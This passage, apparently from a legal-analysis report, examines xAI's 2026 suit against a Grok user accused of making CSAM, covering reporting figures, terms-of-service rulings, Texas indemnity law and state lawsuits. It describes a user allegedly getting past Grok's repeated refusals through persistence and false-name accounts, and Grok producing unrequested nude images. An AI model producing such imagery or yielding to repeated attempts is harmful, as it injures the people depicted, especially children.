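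A defendant in federal court normally has 21 days to answer after receiving the complaint. If he doesn't, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment. The court then generally treats the factual allegations as true, although the plaintiff still has to prove the amount of any damages that are uncertain. xAI could therefore win without anyone testing its description of Grok's safeguards.

Harwood has a reason to say little in the civil case, because prosecutors could use his statements in the criminal one. He can invoke his constitutional right to remain silent, but a civil court may hold that silence against him. He could also ask O'Connor to pause the suit until the criminal case ends.

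The alleged victims could wait longer than xAI for their lawsuits to proceed. If one of the children in Harwood's case sued xAI, the company could use the federal statute it invoked in San José to ask a court to pause her claim until the prosecution ends. The statute would not pause xAI's own suit, because that suit concerns a contract, not an injury to a child.

### xAI's enforcement figures

xAI also used the complaint to describe its enforcement record. It said that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to NCMEC, "resulting in (at least) 244 arrests". That is about 377 reports a day up to the date of the lawsuit. The figures are xAI's own, and The Next Web says this was the first time the company had published such numbers.

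The number of arrests equals 0.33 per cent of the number of reports and 0.47 per cent of the number of suspended accounts. Neither percentage is a success rate, because one person can have several accounts and one account can lead to several reports. xAI may also suspend someone for making sexual images of adults, which would not normally require a report to NCMEC.

Suppose two companies each detect 1,000 offenders, and police arrest 50 from each group. The first company sends one report per offender, while the second sends ten. The first has one arrest for every 20 reports and the second has one for every 200, even though both led to the same number of arrests.

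Timing also distorts the comparison. Police arrested Harwood eight days after his last alleged use of Grok, but other investigations take months. Some people whom xAI reported in June may not have been arrested by mid-July, while some arrests early in the year may have followed reports from 2025. Police may not tell xAI about every arrest, especially outside the United States, which would explain the words "at least". They may also have had other evidence against some of the people they arrested.

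#### Why the quality of a report matters

A company can send many reports without giving the police anything to act on. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, Amazon's AI services sent more than 1.1 million reports to NCMEC in 2025. The police could use none of them because Amazon provided no information about a suspect or a location. NCMEC explains that the reports concerned possible CSAM in datasets for training AI. Excluding them leaves fewer than 400,000 of the year's 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI. More than 182,000 of those involved offenders who possessed AI-generated CSAM, made it or tried to make it.

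The Senate inquiry also criticised xAI. TechNadu's *8 Tech Giants' CSAM Reporting Deficiencies Investigated Following NCMEC Documented Findings* summarises the problem as "Inactionable reports due to limited user information". Senator Charles Grassley, the committee's chairman, wrote to the company to follow up on NCMEC's findings.

xAI replied that its data included names, email addresses and phone numbers where available. It said it had also added internet addresses and session data to help investigators locate users, and that it kept the information for 12 months. These changes could make the 2026 reports more useful than earlier ones, so NCMEC's criticism of past reports may not apply to all 73,604.

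Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot* (2026) contrasts xAI's figures with a February report that the amended Tennessee complaint alleges was incomplete. If true, the allegation shows that at least one report from 2026 had serious gaps, but not how common such gaps were.

xAI's figures also leave out how many abusive requests Grok refused and how many it fulfilled. A rise in reports could mean that xAI had become better at detecting abuse, that more people were attempting it, or both. The Next Web takes the 73,000 reports as evidence that the filter works and also as evidence of how much there is to filter. To judge the safeguards, a court would need to know what share of abusive requests got through and how long xAI took to suspend the people who made them.

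### Whether the lawsuit is a first

Reuters and Maruf called the suit one of the first of its kind, while The Next Web called it the first known case of an AI company suing a user over what its own system produced. Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) said xAI was suing one of its users for the first time.

Clubic's version is too broad, because xAI had already sued Ashley St. Clair in January, on the day she sued the company, according to 1001rss' *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Alleged Explicit Grok Deepfake*. Ars Technica's *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* describes this as a countersuit that accompanied xAI's attempt to move her case. xAI accused her of breaking its terms by suing in New York, not of making abusive images.

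The closest earlier case is Microsoft's 2024 suit against a group that had allegedly stolen customers' access keys and used them to reach the image generator DALL-E through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Tech Brew reports that the group made harmful pictures, including intimate images of celebrities without their consent. xAI is therefore not the first AI provider to sue over images people made by misusing a model it offered.

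But Microsoft accused the group of breaking in. Tech Brew points out that there is no evidence Harwood hacked Grok. He allegedly opened accounts under false names and then gave instructions to a publicly available service. A company can more easily blame an intruder for misusing stolen access than a customer for what its product did at his request, so xAI is in a less comfortable position than Microsoft was.

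In June 2025, Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the company behind an app called CrushAI that could remove clothes from people in photographs, to stop it from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. The case differed from xAI's because Meta was objecting to advertisements that broke its rules, and its own AI had not made the pictures.

| Suit | Defendant | Alleged misconduct | Did the company suing provide the image tool? |
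|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2024 | A group accused of cybercrime | Using stolen keys to make harmful images | Yes |
| Meta, 2025 | The company behind a "nudify" app | Advertising the app despite Meta's rules | No |
| xAI, January 2026 | Ashley St. Clair | Suing outside Texas | Yes, but the suit was not about images she had made |
| xAI, July 2026 | Terry Harwood | Making sexual images through his own accounts | Yes |

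The Harwood suit appears to be the first in which an AI company has sued an ordinary account holder over images he allegedly made with its model. Masnick, who has written about internet law for many years, could not recall any platform suing a user for using its tools.

Tech Brew suggests that a win for xAI could set a precedent that users are responsible for how they use AI's built-in features. The legal effect would probably be smaller, because O'Connor would be deciding whether one man broke a contract, and other trial courts would not have to follow his decision. Nor would the decision bind victims who took no part in the case. A win could still encourage AI companies to bring more such suits, particularly if xAI won quickly and cheaply.

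### Is xAI shifting the blame?

The French technology site Developpez.com says in its headline that xAI can no longer deny that Grok generates CSAM and is suing the user to make him alone bear the responsibility (*xAI d'Elon Musk, ne pouvant plus nier que Grok génère du contenu*). According to the site, xAI wants to appear as the mere supplier of a neutral tool, so that the individual would be liable in any future dispute with victims.

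xAI does describe Grok in these terms. Tech Brew quotes it as calling Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control". The claim about its motive is an inference by Developpez.com. The word "alone" also goes beyond what xAI has reportedly requested. The company wants Harwood to cover its costs, but there is no report that it has asked O'Connor to rule that it owes victims nothing.

xAI does not need Grok to be neutral to win a contract claim, just as a van hire firm can sue a customer who broke its rules even if the van's brakes were worn. Neutrality would matter much more in the suits against xAI, where the company could use it to support a Section 230 defence. This gives some support to the view that xAI had those suits in mind. But lawyers usually try to keep a client's position consistent across cases, so the phrase is weak evidence of why xAI sued.

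Refusing some requests does not make Grok less neutral in the legal sense. The harder question for xAI is whether Grok added the unlawful content when it fulfilled a request.

#### Repeated refusals

The Next Web criticises xAI's account because it "relocates responsibility from the system to the person at the keyboard". On the site's reading, xAI accepts that Grok can produce such material but argues that Grok tried not to. The site asks whether a company should release a general-purpose image model that "a persistent amateur" can get to produce it.

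xAI's evidence of repeated refusals can support either side. Suppose a filter blocks 99 of every 100 abusive requests, and each attempt has the same chance of success. Someone who tries 100 times then has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one image. If the company closes the account after five refusals, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Even if he opens a second account and gets five more attempts, it is only about 10 per cent.

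Real attempts are not independent in this way, but the calculation shows why a court might consider more than the filter. A record of many refusals would suggest both that Harwood knew his requests were forbidden and that xAI had information it could have used to stop him. No outlet has reported the number of refusals or when xAI closed his accounts. The false identities help xAI on the second point, because it may have been unable to tell that one person was behind both accounts.

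The Next Web also says that Grok could refuse most attempts and still be the most productive source of this material ever built. A system that refuses most attempts can still produce many images if enough people use it, but the comparison with other sources lacks support. The accompanying estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate covers only Grok, over eleven days in late December and early January.

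#### What xAI has admitted

The A.V. Club described the suit as an acknowledgement that people can still make CSAM with Grok. "Still" is an overstatement, because the alleged conduct ended in February and xAI filed the complaint in July. The A.V. Club also said Musk had declined to update Grok's safeguards. That overlooks the limits announced in January, although testers soon found gaps in them.

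xAI has told a federal court that a user managed to create CSAM with Grok. Plaintiffs in the cases against xAI could generally offer that statement as evidence, because courts let a party's own words be used against it. xAI would then struggle to argue that Grok could not produce such material, but it could still argue that Harwood manipulated Grok and that its safeguards were reasonable.

The Next Web contrasts the complaint with Musk's January statement that he knew of no naked underage images. The two do not necessarily conflict, because Harwood allegedly kept using Grok for five weeks after the statement, and Musk may not have known about Harwood's earlier images.

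#### The timing and the choice of defendant

Deepfake Watch, a newsletter from the Indian fact-checking organisation BOOM, argues that xAI sued when it did because of its own legal troubles. The Tennessee plaintiffs filed their amended complaint on 7 July, a week before xAI sued Harwood. South Carolina had announced his arrest four months earlier, so the company could have acted sooner. But xAI may have needed that time to investigate, and there is no public evidence of why it chose July.

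The newsletter makes a stronger point when it calls Harwood an ideal test case because he is "impossible to root for". If xAI wanted a court to enforce its terms against a user, it would have trouble finding a less sympathetic defendant. Harwood also has little incentive to seek evidence of how xAI trained Grok or what its employees knew, which the Tennessee plaintiffs need to win.

Deepfake Watch weakens its case by saying that Grok created CSAM 23,000 times. That figure comes from the Center's estimate, which did not establish how many of the images were illegal. The newsletter also compares xAI with Meta, citing a Delaware decision that Meta's insurers did not have to pay over its child-safety cases because the company's design choices were intentional. That decision was about insurance and did not establish that Meta owed money to any child.

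#### An objection from a supporter of user liability

Masnick has long argued that users, not platforms, should be liable for what they do, which gives his criticism of xAI particular weight. He writes that if the allegations are true, Harwood did something "genuinely monstrous" and his victims deserve justice. But he compares xAI to a man in a television comedy sketch who, dressed as a hot dog, joins the search for whoever crashed a hot dog car.

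He considers it unfair that xAI wants one user to pay for some of the consequences without mentioning that it built and promoted the tool. xAI had no legal duty to include Musk's jokes in its complaint. A plaintiff sets out the facts that support its claim and the defendant is expected to raise the rest, which works badly if the defendant never answers.

Masnick also fears that xAI could use the same argument against people who have committed no crime. The company's breach claim relies on its terms of service, which prohibit much that is not criminal. He asks whether Musk could take any user to court before the same judge if any violation is enough. A company can in principle sue over any breach of contract, but it would have to prove a loss or persuade a judge to grant an injunction, and few ordinary users would be worth the legal fees. The threat could still discourage people from using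 Grok in ways that are lawful but break xAI's rules.

Clubic asks whether the user or the developer is responsible for what an AI produces. The Harwood suit cannot settle that question because the judge is deciding only the dispute between xAI and the user.

### The case for suing Harwood

The conduct xAI alleges would include serious crimes, and the company's rules explicitly prohibited it. A company that discovers such conduct has good reasons to sue as well as close the account. In court, it can seek an enforceable ban, recover some of its costs and warn other users that a false name may not protect them.

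xAI can also sue an offender without denying its own duty, since a user and a company can both owe the same victim a duty. xAI can argue, as defendants often do, that it owes victims nothing and that, if a court disagrees, the person who deliberately caused the harm should repay the company.

The deliberate wrongdoer should arguably bear the final cost. If Grok repeatedly refused Harwood's requests, he knew he was asking for something forbidden, whereas many victims allege only that xAI was careless or released a defective product. The argument is weaker if victims prove the more serious allegation, that xAI knew Grok would produce CSAM and released it anyway.

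xAI's cooperation with the police also deserves some credit if its reports helped them to find Harwood. They arrested him within days of his last alleged use of Grok, and an arrest may have protected children in a way that no payment could. It would still be possible for xAI to have detected him well and stopped him too late.

xAI's suit could hurt the victims because xAI may compete with them for Harwood's money. Suppose he has $100,000, xAI wins a judgment for $80,000 and a victim later wins one for $150,000. If xAI collects first, only $20,000 is left for her. She could still try to recover the rest from xAI, but she would have to prove that the company was liable too.

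## August to October 2026: whether Grok's terms bind users and can move the cost to them

xAI can enforce its terms of service against Terry Harwood only if he agreed to them. Between August and October 2026, two federal judges in California held that Grok users had not agreed, because xAI had put its notice of the terms where people were unlikely to see it. Neither ruling binds the Texas court that has the Harwood case. If that court does find a contract, it will also have to decide whether the indemnity clause can make a user pay for xAI's own failings.

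### When a click makes a contract

A website's terms can bind someone who never reads them, as long as she had a fair chance to notice them and did something that signalled agreement. Courts are most willing to enforce a "clickwrap", which requires the user to tick a box or press a button to accept the terms. They usually refuse to enforce a "browsewrap", in which the company puts a link somewhere on the site and treats any visit as agreement. Grok uses a "sign-in wrap", which falls between the two. The page carries a notice that anyone who continues agrees to the terms, but the user takes no separate step to accept them.

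Under California law, if the user did not actually know about the terms, the company must show two things:

- The page gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms.
- The user did something that unambiguously showed agreement.

Courts judge the notice by how the page looked and what kind of transaction it was. A person expects terms when opening a bank account but probably not when checking a weather forecast.

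### Grok's sign-up and chat screens

Judge Beth Labson Freeman applied this test on 13 August in a privacy suit, Skaggs v. X.AI. Austin Skaggs had sued in San José on behalf of Grok's US users, alleging that xAI disclosed their private queries to third parties. xAI asked to move the case to northern Texas under its forum-selection clause. According to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, everyone accepted that the case should move if Skaggs had agreed to the terms. The motion therefore depended on whether a contract existed.

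Skaggs had opened his account in September 2025. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the sign-up page he saw had a black background, a large white heading and four buttons for signing up through X, email, Apple or Google. A line for existing users appeared below the buttons, followed by empty space. The words "By continuing, you agree to xAI's Terms of Service and Privacy Policy" were at the very bottom in grey, with the names of the two documents in white, underlined and linked.

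xAI called this "a prominent banner" directly beneath every sign-up button. Freeman rejected that description. A user chooses one of the four buttons and then has no reason to read the rest of the page. Even someone who chooses the lowest button next comes to a line that does not concern new users. The white links stood out from the black background but barely from the light grey words beside them, and other white text on the page was not a link at all.

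xAI also argued that Skaggs had agreed again whenever he typed a query, because the chat page stated that anyone messaging Grok accepted the terms. The company told the court that this notice was directly beneath the query box. Freeman called that "patently untrue". The box was in the top third of the page and the notice was at the very bottom, where its links were not even underlined.

The ruling on the chat page could affect victims as well as users. By xAI's reasoning, a woman who asks Grok to delete a picture of her accepts the terms by doing so, including the Texas clause and the indemnity. Freeman's reasoning implies that she doesn't, at least if the page she uses has the same design.

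Freeman agreed with xAI that a reasonable person in Skaggs's position would expect some terms to apply. Skaggs had opened an account although Grok did not require one, and had then used it repeatedly for questions about his health and finances. But that expectation did not make up for the inconspicuous notice.

On 22 October Judge Noël Wise reached the same conclusion about the same sign-up page in Rose v. X.AI. Devin Rose alleges that xAI used deceptive automatic renewals to sell subscriptions to SuperGrok, a version of the chatbot that cost him $30 a month. xAI wanted to send his claims to arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the court. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force Arbitration in SuperGrok Auto-Renewal Class Action* (2026), users could opt out of the arbitration clause by email within 30 days of opening an account. Users who had not noticed the terms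 were unlikely to know they could opt out.

xAI argued that its page was uncluttered and that a reasonable user would see everything on it. Wise accepted that a simple layout can draw attention to a notice. But in the appeals court decisions xAI cited, users had also ticked a box or pressed a button to acknowledge the terms, a step that xAI had left out.

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thinks those decisions were less conclusive than Wise suggested. But his *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases* (2026) identifies another possible flaw in the page, which Wise did not expressly address. The notice refers to "continuing", while the buttons say "sign up", so a user might not realise that pressing one meant agreeing to the terms.

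xAI could easily correct most of these faults by moving the notice above the buttons or adding a box to tick. A new page would help it against people who sign up later, but it would not change what earlier users saw.

### Where courts have enforced the Texas clause

xAI told Freeman that five earlier courts had enforced its own forum-selection clause or that of its sister company, X Corp. Most of these decisions concerned the social network's terms, which X presents on different screens. Freeman found that each case differed from Skaggs's, according to PPC Land:

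- In two of them, the people suing had conceded that they saw the terms.
- In Taddeo-Waite v. X Corp., the links were blue and sat between the buttons that users had to press.
- In Doe v. X Corp., the page had similar links, and X had also displayed a banner about its new terms for a month.
- In Williams v. X Corp., the court had not considered whether a contract existed.

In one of the cases where the plaintiffs had seen the terms, the software company Eliza Labs sued X on antitrust grounds. MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025) reports that Eliza Labs failed to show the "grave inconvenience" needed to avoid a valid clause setting where disputes are heard. Once a company proves that a contract exists, its opponent has few ways to avoid the agreed court.

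X has continued to win such motions. On 15 October, a week before the ruling in Rose, a federal judge in New York sent Chen v. X Corp. to Texas. Chen had signed up on a page with a blue link to the terms near the button. In October 2024 he had also clicked "Got It" on a pop-up announcing new terms, which contained the Texas clause. Goldman doubts that the click should count as agreement, because the pop-up included no notice that it would.

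X won some of its cases against people who had no lawyer or did not respond. Chen had no lawyer, and neither did the plaintiff in Taddeo-Waite. In that case, X relied partly on a screenshot from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Twitter’s TOS Formation Upheld* (2025). The parties were confused about which sign-up screen applied. In another case, the plaintiff filed no response to X's motion, according to the order published by Counsel Stack (2026). The decisions still have some value as precedents, but a well-prepared opponent might have tested X's evidence harder.

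| Case | Whose terms | What the court knew about notice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliza Labs, October 2025 | X | The plaintiffs had seen the terms | Moved to Texas |
| Taddeo-Waite, November 2025 | X | Blue links between the buttons | Moved to Texas |
| Skaggs, August 2026 | xAI | Grey notice at the bottom of both screens | Stayed in California |
| Chen, October 2026 | X | Blue link near the button, then a "Got It" pop-up | Moved to Texas |
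| Rose, October 2026 | xAI | The same sign-up page as in Skaggs | No arbitration |

#### Doe v. X.AI stays in San José

The class action over altered photographs, Doe v. X.AI, is against the makers of Grok, but xAI relied on the terms that three of the four plaintiffs had allegedly accepted as users of X. It said each of them had clicked "Got it" twice and had kept using X through June 2026, which the terms treat as consent. It also said three judges in the same district had already enforced the clause, KQED reported.

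The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen and had not specified which screen each plaintiff saw. They also objected that X had revised its terms during the lawsuit. One plaintiff had joined the site under an early version of the terms, which did not bind users to future changes.

Law360 reported that Judge Pitts kept the case in San José on 28 September, but that alone does not show that the X users had no contract. A judge can also keep a case because the clause does not cover the claims, or because a plaintiff never agreed to it. The Doe complaint does not allege that the fourth plaintiff used X, so "Got it" could not bind her.

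Courts can also object to a clause that lets a company change the contract whenever it likes. On 11 August a federal appeals court refused to send tenants' claims against a rent-payment website to arbitration, even though the tenants had apparently ticked a box accepting the terms. The company had reserved the right to change those terms without notice, so the court held under Maryland law that it had not bound itself to arbitrate. X, by contrast, announced its change of terms in a pop-up.

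#### St. Clair: sued for suing in New York

Ashley St. Clair has a weaker position on contract formation because she conceded that she had seen the terms. The federal court in New York enforced the Texas clause against her on 23 June. According to Mealey's, the judge then declined to delay the transfer because St. Clair had not shown that her request to the appeals court was likely to succeed.

Accounts differ on which contract xAI accused her of breaking when it sued her in Texas. NewsNation's *Mother of Elon Musk’s child sues his AI company* describes an xAI user agreement, while Goldman says the company relied on the terms of her X account.

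St. Clair asked Judge Reed O'Connor to dismiss the suit, calling it "jurisdictional bullying" in a filing reported on Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*. In August, xAI asked the judge to let the suit continue, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

xAI might struggle to prove a substantial loss. A transfer would put the case in the court where xAI says she agreed to sue, so its remaining loss would mainly be the cost of getting the case moved. Each side normally pays its own legal fees in the US, and courts disagree about whether a company can recover those fees as damages for breach of a forum clause.

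O'Connor's court issued an order in the case on 20 October. The order would be a poor guide for most Grok users, whatever its effect on St. Clair, because she had conceded the point on which Skaggs and Rose won.

St. Clair can also argue that an agreement about her own use of an online service does not govern pictures that strangers made of her. If a court accepted xAI's broader reading of the contract, a victim with an account would have to sue in Texas, while a victim without one could choose another proper court.

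### Why the California rulings do not bind Texas

One trial judge's rulings do not bind another. Freeman and Wise had to follow the federal appeals court for the western states, but that court has no authority over O'Connor. Appeals from his decisions go to the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas.

State law governs whether a contract exists, so O'Connor could also apply different rules. Texas courts consider notice and agreement too, but he could find the same grey text adequate.

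California judges sometimes leave such questions to Texas judges. In August the Fifth Circuit (2026) described an earlier dispute in which the watchdog Media Matters had asked a California court for help against X. The California judge refused and said the Texas judge should decide whether Media Matters had lost its right to rely on the forum clause.

The choice of Texas has also drawn criticism. X's clause has sent disputes to the Northern District of Texas since November 2024, although ABA Journal's *Your lawsuit against X is required to be filed in Texas* notes that the company's headquarters are in a different federal district. Goldman told KQED that the choice was "a form of judge shopping". O'Connor is one of the few federal judges in Fort Worth, and his financial disclosure for 2023 listed stock in Tesla, another of Musk's companies.

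It is unclear what a judge elsewhere could do if asked to enforce a forum selection clause written to steer cases to sympathetic judges. Transnational Litigation Blog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* discusses this question but reports no known case that had answered it.

In February 2026, O'Connor dismissed a proposed class action against X Corp. by a man whose intimate photographs someone had shared on the site. According to Law360's *Doe v. X Corp. et al*, O'Connor found that nobody had "produced" the photographs through fraud or misrepresentation, as the law required for damages. The ruling depended on the wording of a statute, so it is weak evidence that O'Connor sympathizes with Musk, but it does show why a plaintiff might care which judge interprets that wording.

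#### What Harwood could argue

Harwood could still cite the California rulings, which O'Connor might find persuasive. Skaggs signed up about three months before Harwood allegedly began using Grok, so both men may have seen the same sign-up page. xAI would have to show what appeared on the screen when Harwood opened each account.

If xAI could prove that the user actually knew the terms, the page's design would no longer matter. But Grok's alleged refusals would not show that he had seen a promise to pay xAI's legal bills.

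Without a contract, the court might also lack power over Harwood, who lives in South Carolina. A Texas court generally needs some connection between an out-of-state defendant and Texas. A forum-selection clause supplies one, because people can consent in advance to a particular court. Without that clause, xAI would have to show another connection. But Harwood would lose the right to object to the court's power over him if he took part in the case without raising the objection promptly.

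Harwood might also object to the courthouse. PPC Land quotes xAI's 2025 clause, which sends disputes "exclusively" to state and federal courts in Tarrant County, where Fort Worth is. Only the version that took effect on 10 April 2026 allows suits anywhere in the federal district. xAI sued Harwood in Wichita Falls, in another county, and his last alleged use of Grok was seven weeks before the new clause took effect. If the 2025 clause governs his accounts, xAI may have filed in the wrong place. He would gain little from the objection, because the case would probably move to Fort Worth, where O'Connor also sits.

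### What the indemnity clause covers

If Harwood did accept the terms, xAI wants to use them to pass on the cost of any claims by his alleged victims. Techdirt reproduces the indemnity clause from the complaint. The user promises to "indemnify, defend, and hold harmless" xAI and its affiliates, which means paying for their lawyers as well as for any judgment against them. The promise covers claims and costs related to any of the following:

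1. the user's access to Grok or use of it
2. the user's content or Grok's output
3. the user's breach of the terms or of any law
4. a claim by someone else that results from these things, for example over privacy, the use of a person's likeness, or harm from content the user made or shared

The first item is so broad that the others add little, because it requires no wrongdoing by the user. Read literally, it would apply to a user who asked for an innocent picture of a celebrity and received a nude one, as a reporter did when she tried Spicy mode in August 2025. If the celebrity sued xAI, the company could bill that user for the costs.

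xAI has since changed the wording. ConductAtlas' *User Indemnification Obligation To xAI* quotes a shorter version from May 2026, which covers the user's "use of the Service and Output", the user's input and any violation of the terms. This version is almost as broad. xAI revised the terms again on 12 October, and ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such changes, has not checked the May clause against that revision.

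According to ConductAtlas's automated summary, the October terms put disputes under Texas law and in Texas courts, with arbitration as a fallback, and users give up the right to join class actions. The changes came after everything Harwood allegedly did, so the relevant contract is the one in force when he used Grok, assuming he accepted it.

### Texas limits on making someone else pay for your fault

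Suppose a customer rents a ladder and signs a form promising to cover "any and all claims" arising from its use. A rung breaks because the rental company never inspected the ladder, which falls on a passer-by. Under Texas law, the company probably could not use that form to make the customer pay for the company's failure to inspect.

The Texas Supreme Court adopted the express-negligence rule in Ethyl v. Daniel Construction in 1987. Under this rule, a company that wants someone else to pay for the consequences of its negligence must say so specifically in the contract. General wording is not enough, however broad. The court later extended the rule to strict liability.

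Second, the clause must be conspicuous. In Dresser v. Page Petroleum (1993), the court held that a reasonable person should be able to notice it, for example because it is in capitals or contrasting type. The company doesn't have to meet this requirement if the other party actually knew about the clause. Lawyers call these two requirements the fair-notice rules.

xAI's complaint describes its clause as "clear and conspicuous". That description addresses the second requirement but not the first. The clause, as quoted, mentions the user's conduct, content and violations. It does not mention xAI's negligence or a defect in Grok, which are the main accusations in many of the victims' suits.

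The same weakness could prevent xAI from recovering its legal fees. In Fisk Electric v. Constructors & Associates (1994), a company sued for negligence wanted another firm to cover its defence costs. The Texas Supreme Court held that the other firm owed nothing, whether or not the company had been negligent, because their contract did not satisfy the express-negligence rule. xAI could therefore defeat a victim's negligence claim and still have to pay its own lawyers.

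xAI might respond that these rules grew out of disputes between businesses, often in construction and the oil industry, and should not protect someone who deliberately made CSAM. A judge may have some sympathy with that. But the express-negligence rule depends on the wording of the contract, not on how badly the person who signed it behaved.

#### Deliberate wrongdoing by the company

Better wording might not help xAI if a victim proved that it acted knowingly. Courts are reluctant to enforce contracts that protect a party from the consequences of its own deliberate wrongdoing, because such contracts weaken the incentive to obey the law. In Zachry Construction v. Port of Houston Authority (2014), the Texas Supreme Court refused to let a contract clause shield the port from liability for deliberately and wrongfully interfering with a builder's work.

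If a victim won under Masha's Law by proving that xAI knowingly produced or held CSAM, that would show the company had committed a federal crime. xAI would then be asking a judge to make a customer reimburse it for the damages it owed for that crime, even if the customer had committed one too.

A court is therefore most likely to enforce the indemnity when xAI is least at fault, for example when a claim blames the company only for what the user did. Victims are also least likely to win such claims against xAI.

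#### Before any victim has sued

xAI's request for indemnity may also be premature. Federal courts decide actual disputes and do not give advice about events that may never happen. Lawyers describe a claim as "ripe" when the facts have developed far enough for a court to decide it.

The claim that Harwood broke the terms is ripe, because the alleged breach has already happened. The indemnity claim is less clearly ripe. When Techdirt covered the complaint, none of Harwood's alleged victims appeared to have sued xAI, and nobody can yet know what a victim would accuse the company of or whether she would win. Under the express-negligence rule, what she accuses xAI of could decide whether Harwood owes anything under the indemnity.

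Courts often separate the duty to pay for a defence from the duty to pay a judgment. The duty to pay for a defence can arise as soon as a victim sues, but courts usually wait to decide the duty to pay a judgment until what the company owes has been established. O'Connor could therefore rule that Harwood broke the contract and leave the indemnity for later. He could decide the indemnity sooner if he thought a victim's lawsuit was sufficiently likely, but he could not yet calculate the amount.

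### Who pays: an invented example

In a hypothetical case, a victim sues xAI for negligence and wins $150,000. The user who made the image has $20,000 and no insurance.

Suppose first that a court holds xAI liable for the full $150,000 and that the indemnity clause is valid. The clause does not affect the victim's claim, so she collects the full amount from xAI without waiting for it to recover anything from the user. xAI then claims $150,000 from the user but gets only the $20,000 he has, so it bears the other $130,000.

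If xAI had also spent $200,000 on lawyers, the clause would raise his debt to $350,000, but the company would still collect only $20,000.

If the clause is void, the victim still receives $150,000, but xAI cannot use the contract to recover the $20,000. It bears the full $150,000 unless it has another legal basis for making the user contribute.

The result changes more if the court divides the fault. If it assigns 70 per cent to the user and 30 per cent to xAI, their shares are $105,000 and $45,000. If the law lets the victim collect everything from either of them, she takes the full $150,000 from xAI. xAI can then ask the user for his $105,000 share without relying on the clause, but it again gets only $20,000 and bears $130,000.

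If each party owes only its own share, xAI pays $45,000 and the user pays $20,000, which is all the user has. The victim receives $65,000 and does not recover the remaining $85,000.

| Outcome in court | Victim receives | User pays | xAI bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI owes everything, clause valid | $150,000 | $20,000 to xAI | $130,000 |
| xAI owes everything, clause void | $150,000 | Nothing | $150,000 |
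| Fault split, victim can collect everything from xAI, clause void | $150,000 | $20,000 to xAI | $130,000 |
| Fault split, each owes only its share, clause void | $65,000 | $20,000 to the victim | $45,000 |
| Fault split, each owes only its share, clause valid and xAI collects first | $45,000 | $20,000 to xAI | $25,000 |

The clause can hurt the victim only in the last row. She still has a legal right to $105,000 from the user, but xAI has also claimed $45,000 from him under the contract and taken the only money he had.

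Where a victim sues could therefore matter more than whether the clause is valid. In Texas, a defendant generally owes the full damages only if it bears more than 50 per cent of the fault, with exceptions for certain crimes. In California negligence cases, each defendant normally owes only its own share of damages for distress, and those damages may be most of what a victim of a fake image can claim. Masha's Law does not divide its fixed $150,000 by fault, so a victim who met its stricter knowledge requirement would have a stronger argument for collecting the full amount from xAI.

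## January to November 2026: US states and a city act against xAI

States and cities can sue xAI without having agreed to Grok's sign-up terms, so the Texas clause that moved Ashley St. Clair's case does not bind them. Public authorities began with a letter on 23 January 2026, in which 35 attorneys general, from 31 states, three territories and the District of Columbia, demanded that xAI stop Grok from making NCII and CSAM. By the end of November, a city and two states had sued xAI, and another state had passed a law against tools that undress people in photographs.

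### The attorneys general's letter

D.C. Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood* lists what the coalition wanted. xAI was to explain how it would:

- make Grok incapable of creating such images
- remove the ones it had already made
- act against the users responsible
- let every X user decide whether Grok could edit their content

xAI can say that it did what the attorneys general asked about users when it sued Terry Harwood six months later. But they did not treat users as the whole problem. The law firm Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* notes that the letter acknowledged the part played by "bad actors" and similar trouble on other AI platforms, but still singled out Grok for "special attention". The coalition's reason was that xAI had built explicit content into its models and advertised it. In a passage quoted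 by the newspaper group CNHI, the letter describes the ability to create these images as "a feature, not a bug". Oregon's attorney general, who signed the letter, used the same phrase when he sued in November.

In the letter, the attorneys general also accepted that the January limits appeared to have reduced the number of images, but they wanted proof that the limits would last, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *AG Kaul, Bipartisan Coalition of AGs Demand Action from xAI* (2026). PhillyVoice reported that several of them had met xAI's leaders in the preceding days. A victim whose image dates from February or later can cite the letter as evidence that xAI knew of the danger by then.

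California did not sign. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened his own investigation of xAI on 14 January, the day X announced its stricter limits. An investigation lets him demand documents before he decides whether to sue, whereas the plaintiffs in the private suits have little evidence from inside the company.

### Suing over the promise instead of the picture

Baltimore sued first, on 24 March. City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) accuses xAI, X Corp. and SpaceX of breaking a city ordinance against unfair, abusive or deceptive trade practices. Technical.ly, a technology news site, described the case as one of the first of its kind brought by a local government against an AI company.

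Consumer law lets Baltimore avoid much of the argument over who made an image, because the city has to show that the companies made misleading assurances about Grok. Under Maryland's consumer law, whose definitions the city's ordinance borrows, a practice can be unlawful even if nobody was misled or harmed.

The city relies on several assurances. X's rules promised "zero tolerance for any forms of child sexual exploitation" and allowed adult nudity only if the people shown had consented. In January 2024 Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, told a Senate committee in written testimony that the policy on child exploitation could cover computer-generated images. xAI's Acceptable Use Policy banned pornographic depictions of people's likenesses.

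xAI is using that same policy against Harwood. In Texas the company treats the ban as the user's promise to xAI, while Baltimore treats it as xAI's promise to the public. xAI can reply that a speed limit does not guarantee that nobody speeds. That is a good answer for pictures that users made in private, but a weaker one for @grok's public replies, because there the company's own account posted what X's rules prohibited.

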